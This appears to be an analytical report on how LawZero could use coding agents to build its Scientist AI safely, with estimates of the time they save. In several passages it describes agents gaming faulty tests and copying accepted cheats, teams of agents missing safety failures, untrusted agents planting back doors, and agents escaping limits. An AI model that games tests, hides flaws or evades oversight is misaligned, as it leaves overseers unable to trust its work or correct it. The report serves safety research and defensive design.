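Lean can't prevent this, because an agent would enter the limit on C as a hypothesis and the kernel would check only that the conclusion follows from it. An agent could also make the theorem trivial by changing a definition so that no Predictor counts as dangerous. A person should therefore approve the definitions and lock them before agents start on the proofs. Having the agents prove some obvious facts first would also help, such as that a Predictor which approves every harmful request is dangerous. Ammann similarly argues in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust concentrates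 in the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit those most carefully.

| Premise | Open to proof? | Open to experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| The training objective treats interchangeable outcomes alike | Yes, if LawZero designs it that way | Yes, on small examples |
| Training a real network is symmetric too | Perhaps for simple networks | Tests can find violations |
| Small risks from many answers stay small in total | Yes, for a fixed number of answers and a stated rule for combining risks | Yes, in simulations |
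| The network understands language as people intend | No | Yes |
| Its probabilities converge on the posterior | Only for simplified models | Yes in tiny worlds; not directly on real data |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare, and training doesn't favour them | Only for simplified models | Tests can refute this but not confirm it |
| The data reveal the relevant dangers, and the designers have named the right harms | Not at present | Not at present |

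Ammann directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which funds mathematical guarantees for software and other critical systems. ARIA has changed the programme because of AI progress. It had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work, but cancelled the selection in 2025. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explained that many of the necessary abilities would probably "come online soon by default". According to Ammann, ARIA had decided by May 2026 to move the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models into tools for modelling, proof and human review.

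This was a bet on future models, and the 3SUM proof suggests it was a good one. LawZero probably shouldn't train its own theorem prover either. It would do better to pay people to write the definitions and question the premises.

### Whether the design can work

Faster proofs won't help if the design can't work, and some critics doubt that it can. Commenting on the 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI, Raymond D objected to its claim that the system would have no awareness of its own situation and no lasting goals. Raymond D argued that a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something like lasting goals could arise wherever its model of the world was wrong. The 2026 theory addresses part of this objection by accounting for a Predictor that predicts the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting consequences is different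 from being trained to bring them about. This difference is a good reason to expect fewer goals, but it doesn't rule out goals that arise by accident.

More troublingly, having goals may make a network better at prediction. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* objected that developers build predictors by fitting a model to past observations, not by putting a finished agent in a box and asking it for forecasts. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a system that pursues goals, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

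Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden planner would still need to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, and that few Predictors in any error band make them. But if planning improves predictions, planners could be common in the lowest-error bands, which LawZero wants to reach. They would be dangerous only if they also made coordinated errors about harm, and nobody knows how often they would. Coding agents could start to investigate this by looking for signs of planning in small networks with equal training errors.

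A network might also contain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer helps because it has to write its reasons as sentences with consistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that knowledge the network can't express in words could stay hidden. They argue that it could cause serious harm only through coordinated errors of the kind the theorem covers, so their argument here also depends on C and R being small.

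Forecasts that change the outcome raise a different problem. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 95% chance if it is higher, because customers panic. Either forecast, 5% or 95%, would be correct once published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code, which must follow explicit criteria that people have audited, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. This keeps the choice out of the Predictor, but the system's safety then depends on that code.

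Finally, it may be hard to learn what causes what from a fixed dataset. A falling barometer comes before a storm but doesn't cause it, and the surest way to tell the difference is to intervene. The dataset can include the results of past experiments, and people or separate code can add new evidence for a later version. But the Predictor can't learn from the consequences of its own actions as it goes, so it may fall behind AI systems that can. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much less capable this would make it. LawZero's planned comparison of small models would give a first indication, and LawZero should run it before spending much on certifying the theory.

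## Depending on agents that are not trusted

LawZero can use coding agents without contradicting Bengio's warnings, as long as people choose the design and read the code that the safety argument depends on. In recent experiments, agents copied one another's cheating, and agents in teams left problems for others to fix. LawZero also needs a way to keep working without its agents, because it could lose access to them. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks.

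### Bengio's warning and LawZero's hurry

When 80,000 Hours asked what AI companies should stop doing, Bengio asked them not to "use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation of AI systems". He called this a crazy and dangerous bet. Because AI systems can tell when people are testing them, he wants them to meet a very high standard before anyone lets them design their successors.

But Bengio also said in the same interview that he wanted to get Scientist AI "out of the door as quickly as possible". In an open letter to AI company staff, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he wrote that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. Coding agents save time and do some of the work of people, so LawZero has a reason to want them.

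An earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), proposed Scientist AI partly as a trustworthy tool for building smarter AI more safely. It called this task "particularly dangerous" to attempt with agentic systems, because an untrusted agent might propose code with a back door, a hidden flaw that helps it later, and nobody would notice. Since Scientist AI doesn't exist yet, LawZero would have to build it with the kind of agentic system it was supposed to replace.

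### Whether this is inconsistent

For many products, who made them hardly matters if someone else can check them. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes to a program contain a serious flaw, compared with 0.5% of a careful engineer's. If a check catches 99% of the flaws and passes all the sound code, about 0.05% of the agent's accepted changes are flawed, and about 0.005% of the engineer's. If the check catches only 10% of the flaws, about 4.5% of the agent's accepted changes are flawed, and about 0.45% of the engineer's. The agent's accepted changes are about ten times as likely to be flawed in both cases, but with the better check both risks are so small that few people would care who wrote the code.

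But the catch rate may depend on who wrote the code. A check that finds 99% of honest mistakes could find a much smaller share of deliberately hidden flaws, so its record on ordinary bugs is weak evidence of how well it catches back doors.

Consequence invariance, the property LawZero cares about most, is also hard to check from a Predictor's answers, but Bengio and colleagues think it should be possible to write a training objective that has this property by definition. People could then check the property by reading the code, if it is short and clear enough. This would address a large part of Bengio's worry in the interview, which was about AI-designed code that is too complicated for people to understand or read in full.

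The rest of the worry is harder to answer, because part of the safety argument depends on who designed the training. That argument works only if C, the factor by which training raises the share of dangerous Predictors, is small. The main reason to expect a small C is that nothing in the training process selects for dangerous Predictors. If an agent with its own goals chose the training method, we could no longer assume this, because the method might select for them. The theory also doesn't cover a starting belief that somebody has engineered to steer the Predictor towards harm.

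To exploit this, an agent would have to know which training method leads to a dangerous Predictor, and that is probably beyond any current agent. But Scientist AI is meant to have a safety argument that still holds when AI is much more capable, and LawZero will presumably switch to stronger agents as they come out.

It matters a lot whether the agent only writes code or also chooses the design. If a researcher specifies a function and an agent writes it, another person can check the code against the specification. If the agent also chooses the objective, a reader can confirm that the code does what the agent claims but still not know why the agent picked this objective over a hundred others. An agent that tests 200 objectives and recommends the best one has more or less chosen the design, even if a person formally approves it. Before adopting such an objective, a researcher should also look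 at the rejected ones and be able to explain why the recommended one should work.

Using imperfect AI in the meantime is also part of the original plan. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting existing language models, which are not perfectly reliable, to serve as guardrails until a Scientist AI trained from scratch could replace them. They also suggested making agents safer by limiting what they can do and how far ahead they can plan. An agent that spends an afternoon on one data converter fits this advice much better than one that runs a research programme for a month. Bengio can therefore consistently let agents write code, but not design the Predictor.

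With the Predictor alone, LawZero has less to fear than the companies do, because a bad Predictor has no power to act, while a bad successor to today's agents would have plenty. But LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail, and people will give other agents more freedom because they trust the guardrail. In the interview, Bengio compared a dishonest guardrail to a corrupt prison guard. A guardrail is also supposed to be an independent judge, and it would be less independent when judging Claude's actions if Claude had written most of its code.

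### How agents behave in teams

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio offers hypotheses to explain a series of incidents in which agents cheated, escaped their limits and worked together towards goals nobody had given them. He again blames both stages of training, and adds that some of the goals models learn are vague. A model that learns to please the people who rate it may flatter them or withhold information from them. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, and agents whose goals overlap have a reason to cooperate. Bengio expects the misbehaviour to get worse as models become more capable unless developers change how they train them.

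Two studies from November tested how agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by having the program return the wrong answer for that input.

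Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated. Lone agents were affected too, and 30 of 68 cheated when given the same sentence.

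Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system accepted the cheat. Among warned agents, 20% copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied an accepted one.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty file.

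These results apply directly to the experiment loop, because each agent reads a log of earlier work and research code contains plenty of faulty tests. Suppose a bug makes the answer key for a tiny artificial world give 0.51 when the true posterior is 0.49. A correct program will fail the test, and a cheating agent will add an exception for that world. If the log then marks the exception as a success, later agents will probably do the same. LawZero should therefore start each new problem with a fresh agent, delete known cheats from the log, and tell agents to report tests that look wrong. Vaid didn't test whether deleting cheats helps, but it would prevent later agents from copying them from the log.

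The rates will differ in other settings. About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That is a good reason to test several models before choosing one, but it doesn't justify trusting every Claude model. Another study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

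*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), the other study, looked at carelessness. Agents were asked to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

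Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a lab can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability, or from its results on one other task.

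On the sepsis task, teams did worse mainly because nobody took responsibility for the whole program. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. However, a Claude model identified them from the transcripts after learning how each run had turned out, which may have biased it. They also explained much less of the gap on the news task.

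Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best solution was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

Neither study shows agents plotting against their developers. The cheating partly fits Bengio's account, since agents sought acceptance, but Vaid points out that the file also showed them a method that worked. The sepsis teams had almost the opposite problem to the one Bengio describes, because they kept to their assigned tasks when they should have looked further. Neither study looked for back doors, so neither is evidence that agents would never plant one. LawZero should expect carelessness and copied cheating, and still treat sabotage as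 possible.

### What agents may write

The table divides the code and decisions by how much the safety argument depends on them. The divisions are a judgement based on the theory and the two studies, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Part of the project | What agents may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Plots, file conversion and scripts that launch runs | Write and repair the code | Test it and read samples of the code and output |
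| Scoring programs | Write them, but not to score their own work | Read them and try them on cases with known answers |
| Training objective | Suggest changes and test them on tiny problems | Choose the objective and read every line of the final code |
| Code that decides what feeds back into training | Draft it from a written specification | Read every line, including every later change |
| Starting belief, definition of harm and guardrail threshold | List options and raise objections | Decide |

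The code that decides what feeds back into training should be small and separate from everything else. It includes the program that loads the data, the rule for choosing a saved version of the model, and any automatic search over training settings. If this code were 2,000 lines long, a careful reader covering 200 lines an hour would need ten hours, so two people could each read all of it before a large run. They should reject code that is too long or tangled to follow, even if it passes all its tests.

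A single line can matter a great deal. In the theory paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest an objective with two terms:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past stands for the Predictor's beliefs about what explains the fixed dataset, D_n, and Q_future for its predictions about the future. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the training software treat the beliefs about the past as fixed while it corrects the predictions about the future, so training can't change those beliefs to make the predictions fit better. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet determined whether this is enough to satisfy their formal definition of consequence invariance.

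In most training software, a stop-gradient is one short command, and the program will run without it. Suppose the Predictor gives 0.8 to a past event that did happen, and 0.5 to a future event that should have the same probability as the past one. With squared errors, the total error is

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.13

whether or not the command is there. What changes is the gradient, the slope that training follows downhill. For the belief about the past, the gradient is −0.4 with the command, so training raises the belief towards 1. Without the command it is +0.2, so training lowers a correct belief to bring it closer to the prediction.

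Independent reimplementation is a good way to catch this kind of mistake. A second person implements the objective from the mathematical description, without seeing the first version, and runs both on the same small batch of data. They should compare the gradients as well as the errors, because in this example the errors are identical. If an agent writes the second version, the agent should come from a different company, and a person should still write the description.

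Reading the code is useful only if the finished Predictor came from that code. LawZero should record the exact code, data, settings and random seeds for every important run, and have someone else repeat the run on a clean machine. This costs little for small models. Repeating a large run could cost as much as the first run and may not give exactly the same result, because thousands of chips can add numbers in slightly different orders. For large runs, LawZero could instead repeat short stretches from saved checkpoints and check that the results match the originals within a small margin.

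Somebody also has to be responsible for the whole system. One agent might write a program that records how published forecasts turned out, and another might write a program that picks the saved version with the best average score. Each program does its job, but if the second one reads every score in the folder, LawZero will be choosing Predictors by what happened after release, which breaks consequence invariance. The sepsis teams missed problems like this, which appear only once the parts are put together. Srinivasan and colleagues made an agent responsible for the whole system, but for Scientist AI it should be a named member of staff with the authority to stop a run.

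The agents themselves can carry the same information. A coding agent with internet access might read that an earlier guardrail blocked too many harmless requests, and adjust the next objective to avoid complaints. People on the team could do this too. The theory allows observations made after release to go into a later version's dataset, but they should enter as contextualized records that people can inspect, not through code changes an agent makes because of something it read. Agents working on the objective therefore shouldn't have access to news about earlier versions.

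### What the providers allow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest agents, and all three have restricted the use of their models to build competing ones. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model without its approval. OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, except for models that sort or classify data and that the customer kept in-house. Google's terms for the Gemini API, its service for developers, barred customers from developing models that compete with that service. Companies change these terms often, so LawZero should check the current version before it starts and whenever it renews a contract.

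It is unclear whether Scientist AI competes with these companies. A guardrail that makes Claude or ChatGPT safer seems to complement those products, although the companies also build their own monitors. A Predictor that answers any question in plain language looks much more like a competing product. OpenAI's exception might cover an experimental guardrail used inside LawZero, but it wouldn't cover one that LawZero gave to other companies.

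If a company's model rewrites a billion documents, its output becomes the Predictor's training data, which is close to what these terms were written to prevent. If the company objected, LawZero might have to rebuild the dataset and retrain the Predictor. Replacing a few plotting scripts would be much easier. LawZero should describe the project to each provider and get written permission, not just a researcher's verbal assurance, before using its models for anything that would be hard to redo. The companies say they want safer AI and might well agree.

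### When a model disappears

A company's permission does not help if a government intervenes. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind it calls the arrangement voluntary.

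A Canadian laboratory is more exposed to export controls than an American one, because a future order could cut off foreign customers but not American ones. Funding from Canada and Germany wouldn't prevent that. LawZero already can't use the stronger models that companies keep for themselves, and it could lose access to some of the public ones too.

Losing an agent for 19 days is a nuisance if the staff understand their own code. They would work more slowly and perhaps switch to another company's agent. The loss would be much worse if they relied on the agent to understand the code, especially as nobody could have known on 12 June that the models would be back by July. Having staff read the important code therefore protects LawZero against losing access to an agent as well as against bad code. LawZero should also avoid starting a large training run that depends on one particular agent to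 monitor it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the obvious fallback. Nobody can remotely withdraw a copy that is already on LawZero's machines. The copy also stays the same, so researchers can repeat old work with the same agent. LawZero plans to fine-tune open models anyway, so it will already have people who know how to run them.

The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, which is tolerable for routine programming. The gap may be larger than public benchmarks suggest, if Bengio is right that most open models have overfitted to them. LawZero should compare agents on jobs from its own project, such as repairing a data converter or finding a known bug in a training program.

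Open models aren't more trustworthy just because people can download them, since having the weights doesn't tell anyone what a model will do. Both open models that Vaid tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, though they are too small to be good evidence about the largest open models. The strongest open models are also Chinese, which may worry LawZero's government funders. Running a model offline on LawZero's own machines would keep LawZero's data private, but people would still have to check the code the model writes, as they would with any other agent.

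Data preparation may be the best place to use open models from the start. Rewriting text takes less ability than research, and an open model with a suitable licence would avoid most of the problem with competing products. The open model should come from a different family than the model LawZero fine-tunes, because related models can pass on hidden traits through training data.

For programming, LawZero could use the best closed agents it can get and keep an open one ready. Running a large open model takes chips that could otherwise train the Predictor, so LawZero could use the open agent for only a few real tasks each month and record how much longer they take than with the closed agents. It would then know roughly how much another withdrawal would slow its work, and would find any problems with the open agent before having to depend on it.

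## Estimating how much time the agents save

Engineering is only part of the work of building Scientist AI, so coding agents that make engineering five times faster would speed up the whole project by less than that. In a hypothetical but plausible three-year programme, they would shorten the work from 36 months to about 20. It is unclear from published measurements whether such gains are realistic for LawZero, because most of them cover other kinds of work or older models. A lab that wants to plan around its agents therefore has to measure how much time they save.

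### From faster tasks to an earlier finish

The speed-up factor for a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl originally applied to machines with many processors, combines the factors for several kinds of work. If each kind takes up a share f of the original schedule and has a speed-up factor s, then

new time = old time × (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃ + …)

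The shares and factors here are invented. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the path to Scientist AI won't take a decade, but that is too vague to use in this formula. "Judgement" means choosing questions and designs and deciding which results to believe.

| Kind of work | Share of time | Months without agents | Speed-up factor | Months with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 40% | 14.4 | 5 | 2.9 |
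| Analysis | 20% | 7.2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Waiting for training runs | 25% | 9.0 | 1 | 9.0 |
| Judgement | 15% | 5.4 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Whole programme | 100% | 36.0 | 1.8 | 20.0 |

Averaging the four factors by their shares would give the wrong result (2.8, and a finish after 13 months) because it puts the most weight on engineering, which takes up the least time in the new schedule.

If agents did all the engineering instantly, the programme would take about 17 months instead of 20. Halving the wait for training runs would cut it to 15.5 months. Making analysis twice as fast again would cut it to about 18, as would raising the factor for judgement from 1.2 to 2. A lab that already has good coding agents should therefore probably spend its next dollar on chips or experienced researchers rather than on a more expensive agent. Extra chips help most when several runs are queuing for the same machines.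 A single run rarely finishes twice as fast on twice as many chips, because the chips need time to exchange data.

This advice depends on how much of the programme's time each kind of work takes. If engineering took 70% and the other three kinds took 10% each, the same speed-up factors would cut the programme to 13 months, and engineering would still be the largest part of what remained. A lab therefore needs a record of how it spends its time before it decides what to buy.

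The factors also have to account for the time people spend checking and repairing the agent's work. Suppose a job takes an engineer ten hours alone. With an agent, the engineer spends half an hour writing instructions and an hour and a half checking the result, so the factor is 5. If a hidden bug then takes another three hours to find and fix, the factor falls to 2. If the factor were 2 for all the engineering, the programme would take about 24 months instead of 20.

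The formula assumes that the different kinds of work happen one after another, but engineers often write the next experiment while a model trains. If engineering and training overlapped completely, faster engineering would save 5.4 months rather than 11.5, because the training runs would still take nine months.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up whole fields, based partly on 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), today's AI could roughly double research output in computer science, and automating every non-physical step could multiply it by as much as 15 or 16. These figures depend on the scenarios' assumptions and are not forecasts. In the 36-month example, the nine months of training runs limit the speedup to a factor of 4, however good the agents become.

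### How researchers have measured the speed-up

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial in early 2025. It had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

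The slowdown no longer applies, because agents are much better than the tools of early 2025. But people may still misjudge their own speed. In the 36-month example, a lab that relied on these developers' estimates would plan for 12 months of engineering, but with the measured slowdown the work would take 17.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but neither result clearly differs from zero. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that these figures probably underestimate the time saved, because between 30% and 50% of the developers left some tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20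 without.

Leaving a few such tasks out of a trial can hide the whole gain. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 2.8 times. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the trial will show no speedup.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since developers held back tasks where they expected AI to help a lot.

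METR's latest experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of their own working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

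This is the most relevant result for LawZero, which plans to fine-tune models itself. But the 1.8 factor compares two models, and nobody worked without AI, so it can't be used directly in Amdahl's formula. The task also had a number to improve, and agents do best on tasks of that kind. Only active human time was counted, so the factor is a poor guide to how much sooner the work would finish if the agent runs for hours on its own.

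Surveys are easier to run and can cover a whole working week. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is a speedup of about 1.2 times. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking AI's output. If they didn't subtract this when they answered, the real saving is smaller than they reported.

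The survey is more useful for showing where work piles up. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. LawZero doesn't run physical experiments, but it still has to wait for chips to run its experiments and for people to read the results. If agents propose 20 changes a week and the lab can test 10, there will be 130 untested changes after 13 weeks, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait 13 weeks to be tested.

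Some researchers have measured finished work instead of single tasks or hours. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on a trial that gave 400 social scientists free access to Claude Code for two months. After six months, they had started 14% more projects than a control group but hadn't submitted or posted significantly more papers. The estimated increase in papers was 3.5%, with a confidence interval from −6.4% to +14.5% (Faisal, *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, 2026).

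Six months is a short time in academic publishing, so the extra projects may still become papers. Many people in the control group also used AI (about 25% used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those with free access), so the trial measured the effect of free access, not of AI itself. It also followed 248 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They posted 27% more papers, but they may well have been more productive to begin with. A lab that compares its keenest users with everyone else could easily credit the agents with a difference that existed before anyone used them.

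Companies can also count the code their staff produce, which is easy and covers years of real work. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that adopting coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30%. The number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to more revisions.

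Amdahl's law accounts for part of this. Dubach puts writing code at 25–35% of software development. If the share is 30%, writing code 1.3 times as fast speeds up the whole process by only about 7%, even if reviewers work as quickly as before. For a similar reason, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that its researchers sped up by a factor of more than 2, rather than 8.

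### How a small laboratory could measure it

A small lab can record both the hours its staff spend and the results they get, which few of these studies did. It could use the following procedure:

1. Log every task before starting it. Note the kind of work, the expected hours without an agent, and the test that will show when the task is finished.
2. Have a program pick one task in five for people to do without agents. It should draw only from tasks of up to two days, and only after they are in the log. Staff can exempt a task before the draw, but the log should show how many hours of work they exempted.
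3. Record the hours people spend on instructions, checking and repairs, and separately record how long the task takes from start to finish. METR's developers found this hard because they often did other work while an agent was running.
4. Keep each task open for a month after it is finished. If someone finds a bug, add the repair time to the original task.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know which tasks used agents to check the quality of a sample from both groups.
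6. Record how long each research question takes to reach a validated result, which means that a second person has reproduced it on fresh data. A well-tested negative result counts.

The estimate needs separate entries for checking and repairs because both are common. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code that agents had written to pass a standard set of tests. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists using ChatGPT follow up on its output after about a third of their requests.

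The random draw also makes up for bad estimates. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) points out that software teams are nearly always too optimistic about how long their work will take. This optimism affects tasks with and without agents, so the lab can divide each task's actual hours by its estimate and compare the two groups. Comparing only the agents' times with the estimates would make the agents look slower than they are.

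The experiment doesn't need many tasks. Suppose a lab logs 200 tasks, 40 of them done without agents, and actual times typically differ from the estimates by a factor of about 1.8. A measured speed-up factor of 2 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.5. If the 40 tasks took four hours each instead of the two they would take with agents, the experiment would add 80 working hours, or two weeks of one engineer's time, which is worth spending to avoid an error of several months in the schedule.

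The lab should compare total hours as well as the time a typical task takes. If agents halve the time for nine one-hour jobs but turn a 20-hour job into a 30-hour one, the total rises from 29 hours to 34.5, even though nine of the ten jobs got faster.

A small lab would struggle to assign whole research questions at random, because it answers too few of them in a year. It will have to compare one quarter with the next, and any improvement might come from new chips, new staff or easier questions. But the comparison can still expose a problem. If single tasks take half as long but validated results arrive no sooner, the lab should check its queues for chips and review.

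If hardly anyone is willing to work without agents, the lab can copy METR's latest design and give people a weaker model for some tasks. LawZero could use its fallback open model for this.

### What agents can't speed up much

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. It urges funders to pay for more ways to test ideas. It treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions because computers can do much of the checking. Scientist AI is only partly an exception, because several steps between a working program and a deployed guardrail have to wait for things other than computer checks.

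Training runs are the most obvious of these. Each update to a network's weights starts from the previous one, so the steps can't all happen at once. Agents can make training more efficient, as Karpathy's agent did by 11%. A similar gain would cut the nine months of waiting in the example to about eight, unless the lab used the savings to train a larger model.

Tests on future events are even harder to speed up. A forecast about next year takes a year to check, no matter who wrote the scoring program. The lab needs roughly 80 events to distinguish a Predictor whose 70% claims come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% claims come true 60% of the time. It can ask about all 80 at once, so the number of questions adds little delay. It can also use events that will be settled within a week, but good results on those wouldn't show that the Predictor can handle questions about next year. If the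 lab retrains the Predictor halfway through the test, the results will apply to the old version. Under consequence invariance, the lab also can't use the results to choose between versions.

Outside reviewers also need time to read the theory, repeat the important experiments and try to break the guardrail. They can use agents for some of this, but anyone who vouches for a safety argument has to understand it. Reviews slowed at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study after agents increased the amount of code, so sending outside reviewers a lot of agent-written material would probably cause delays too. LawZero could send them the definitions and the test plan before it has any results, while objections are still easy to address.

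Companies then have to decide whether to use the guardrail. According to Chen and Stratton, firms usually gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a small pilot before adopting a new technology, and the time this takes varies a lot. Adopting a guardrail could take longer than adopting a coding tool because a guardrail can block a customer's legitimate work, and a company would want to know how often that happens.

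If six months of outside testing and six months of adoption followed the 36-month programme, agents would shorten the total from 48 months to 32, a factor of only 1.5. LawZero could save more time by starting testing and adoption early. For instance, a company could run an early guardrail on recordings of its agents' past actions, where the guardrail can't block anything, while LawZero trains the next version. If this shortened the total by six months, it would save about twice as much time as making the engineering instant.

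## Whether capability research gains more from the same tools

The companies that build the most powerful AI agents use coding agents too. If the tools speed up capability research more than they speed up LawZero's work, dangerous AI could arrive before any safer system is ready, even though LawZero is also working faster. Nobody has measured the two gains side by side, but the companies probably gain more over a whole research programme, mainly because they can buy more chips and can adopt any method that works without showing why it is safe. LawZero may gain about as much on an early guardrail, where a lot of the work is ordinary engineering.

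### A race between two projects

Suppose, for illustration, that without coding agents LawZero would need another 60 months to finish the Predictor, and companies would need another 36 months to build agents that could escape human control. If coding agents triple both speeds, the projects take 20 months and 12 months. The Predictor then arrives eight months after the dangerous agents instead of 24, but the companies make as much progress in those eight months as they would have made in 24 without coding agents.

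Let s be LawZero's speed-up factor and r the companies' factor. LawZero finishes first only if

60 / s < 36 / r, which means s > 1.67 × r

So if the companies work three times as fast, LawZero has to work more than five times as fast. If LawZero also needs six months of outside testing that nobody can shorten, it has to finish everything else in under six months, which means working more than 10 times as fast. If the companies worked six times as fast, they would finish in six months, and no speed-up would be enough for LawZero because the testing alone would take that long.

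LawZero can be useful before it finishes the Predictor, because it plans to release an early guardrail. Suppose the guardrail needs 24 months of work and the same six months of testing.

| Situation | Guardrail ready | Dangerous agents ready | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses coding agents | 24 + 6 = 30 months | 36 months | Guardrail, by 6 months |
| Both work three times as fast | 8 + 6 = 14 months | 12 months | Dangerous agents, by 2 months |

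The equal speed-up reversed the order because it shortened everything except the testing. An equal speed-up helps less when more of a side's time is fixed, meaning that AI can't shorten it. The companies have fixed steps too, such as long training runs. If these took six of their 36 months, the companies would need 16 months at triple speed, and the guardrail would again come first.

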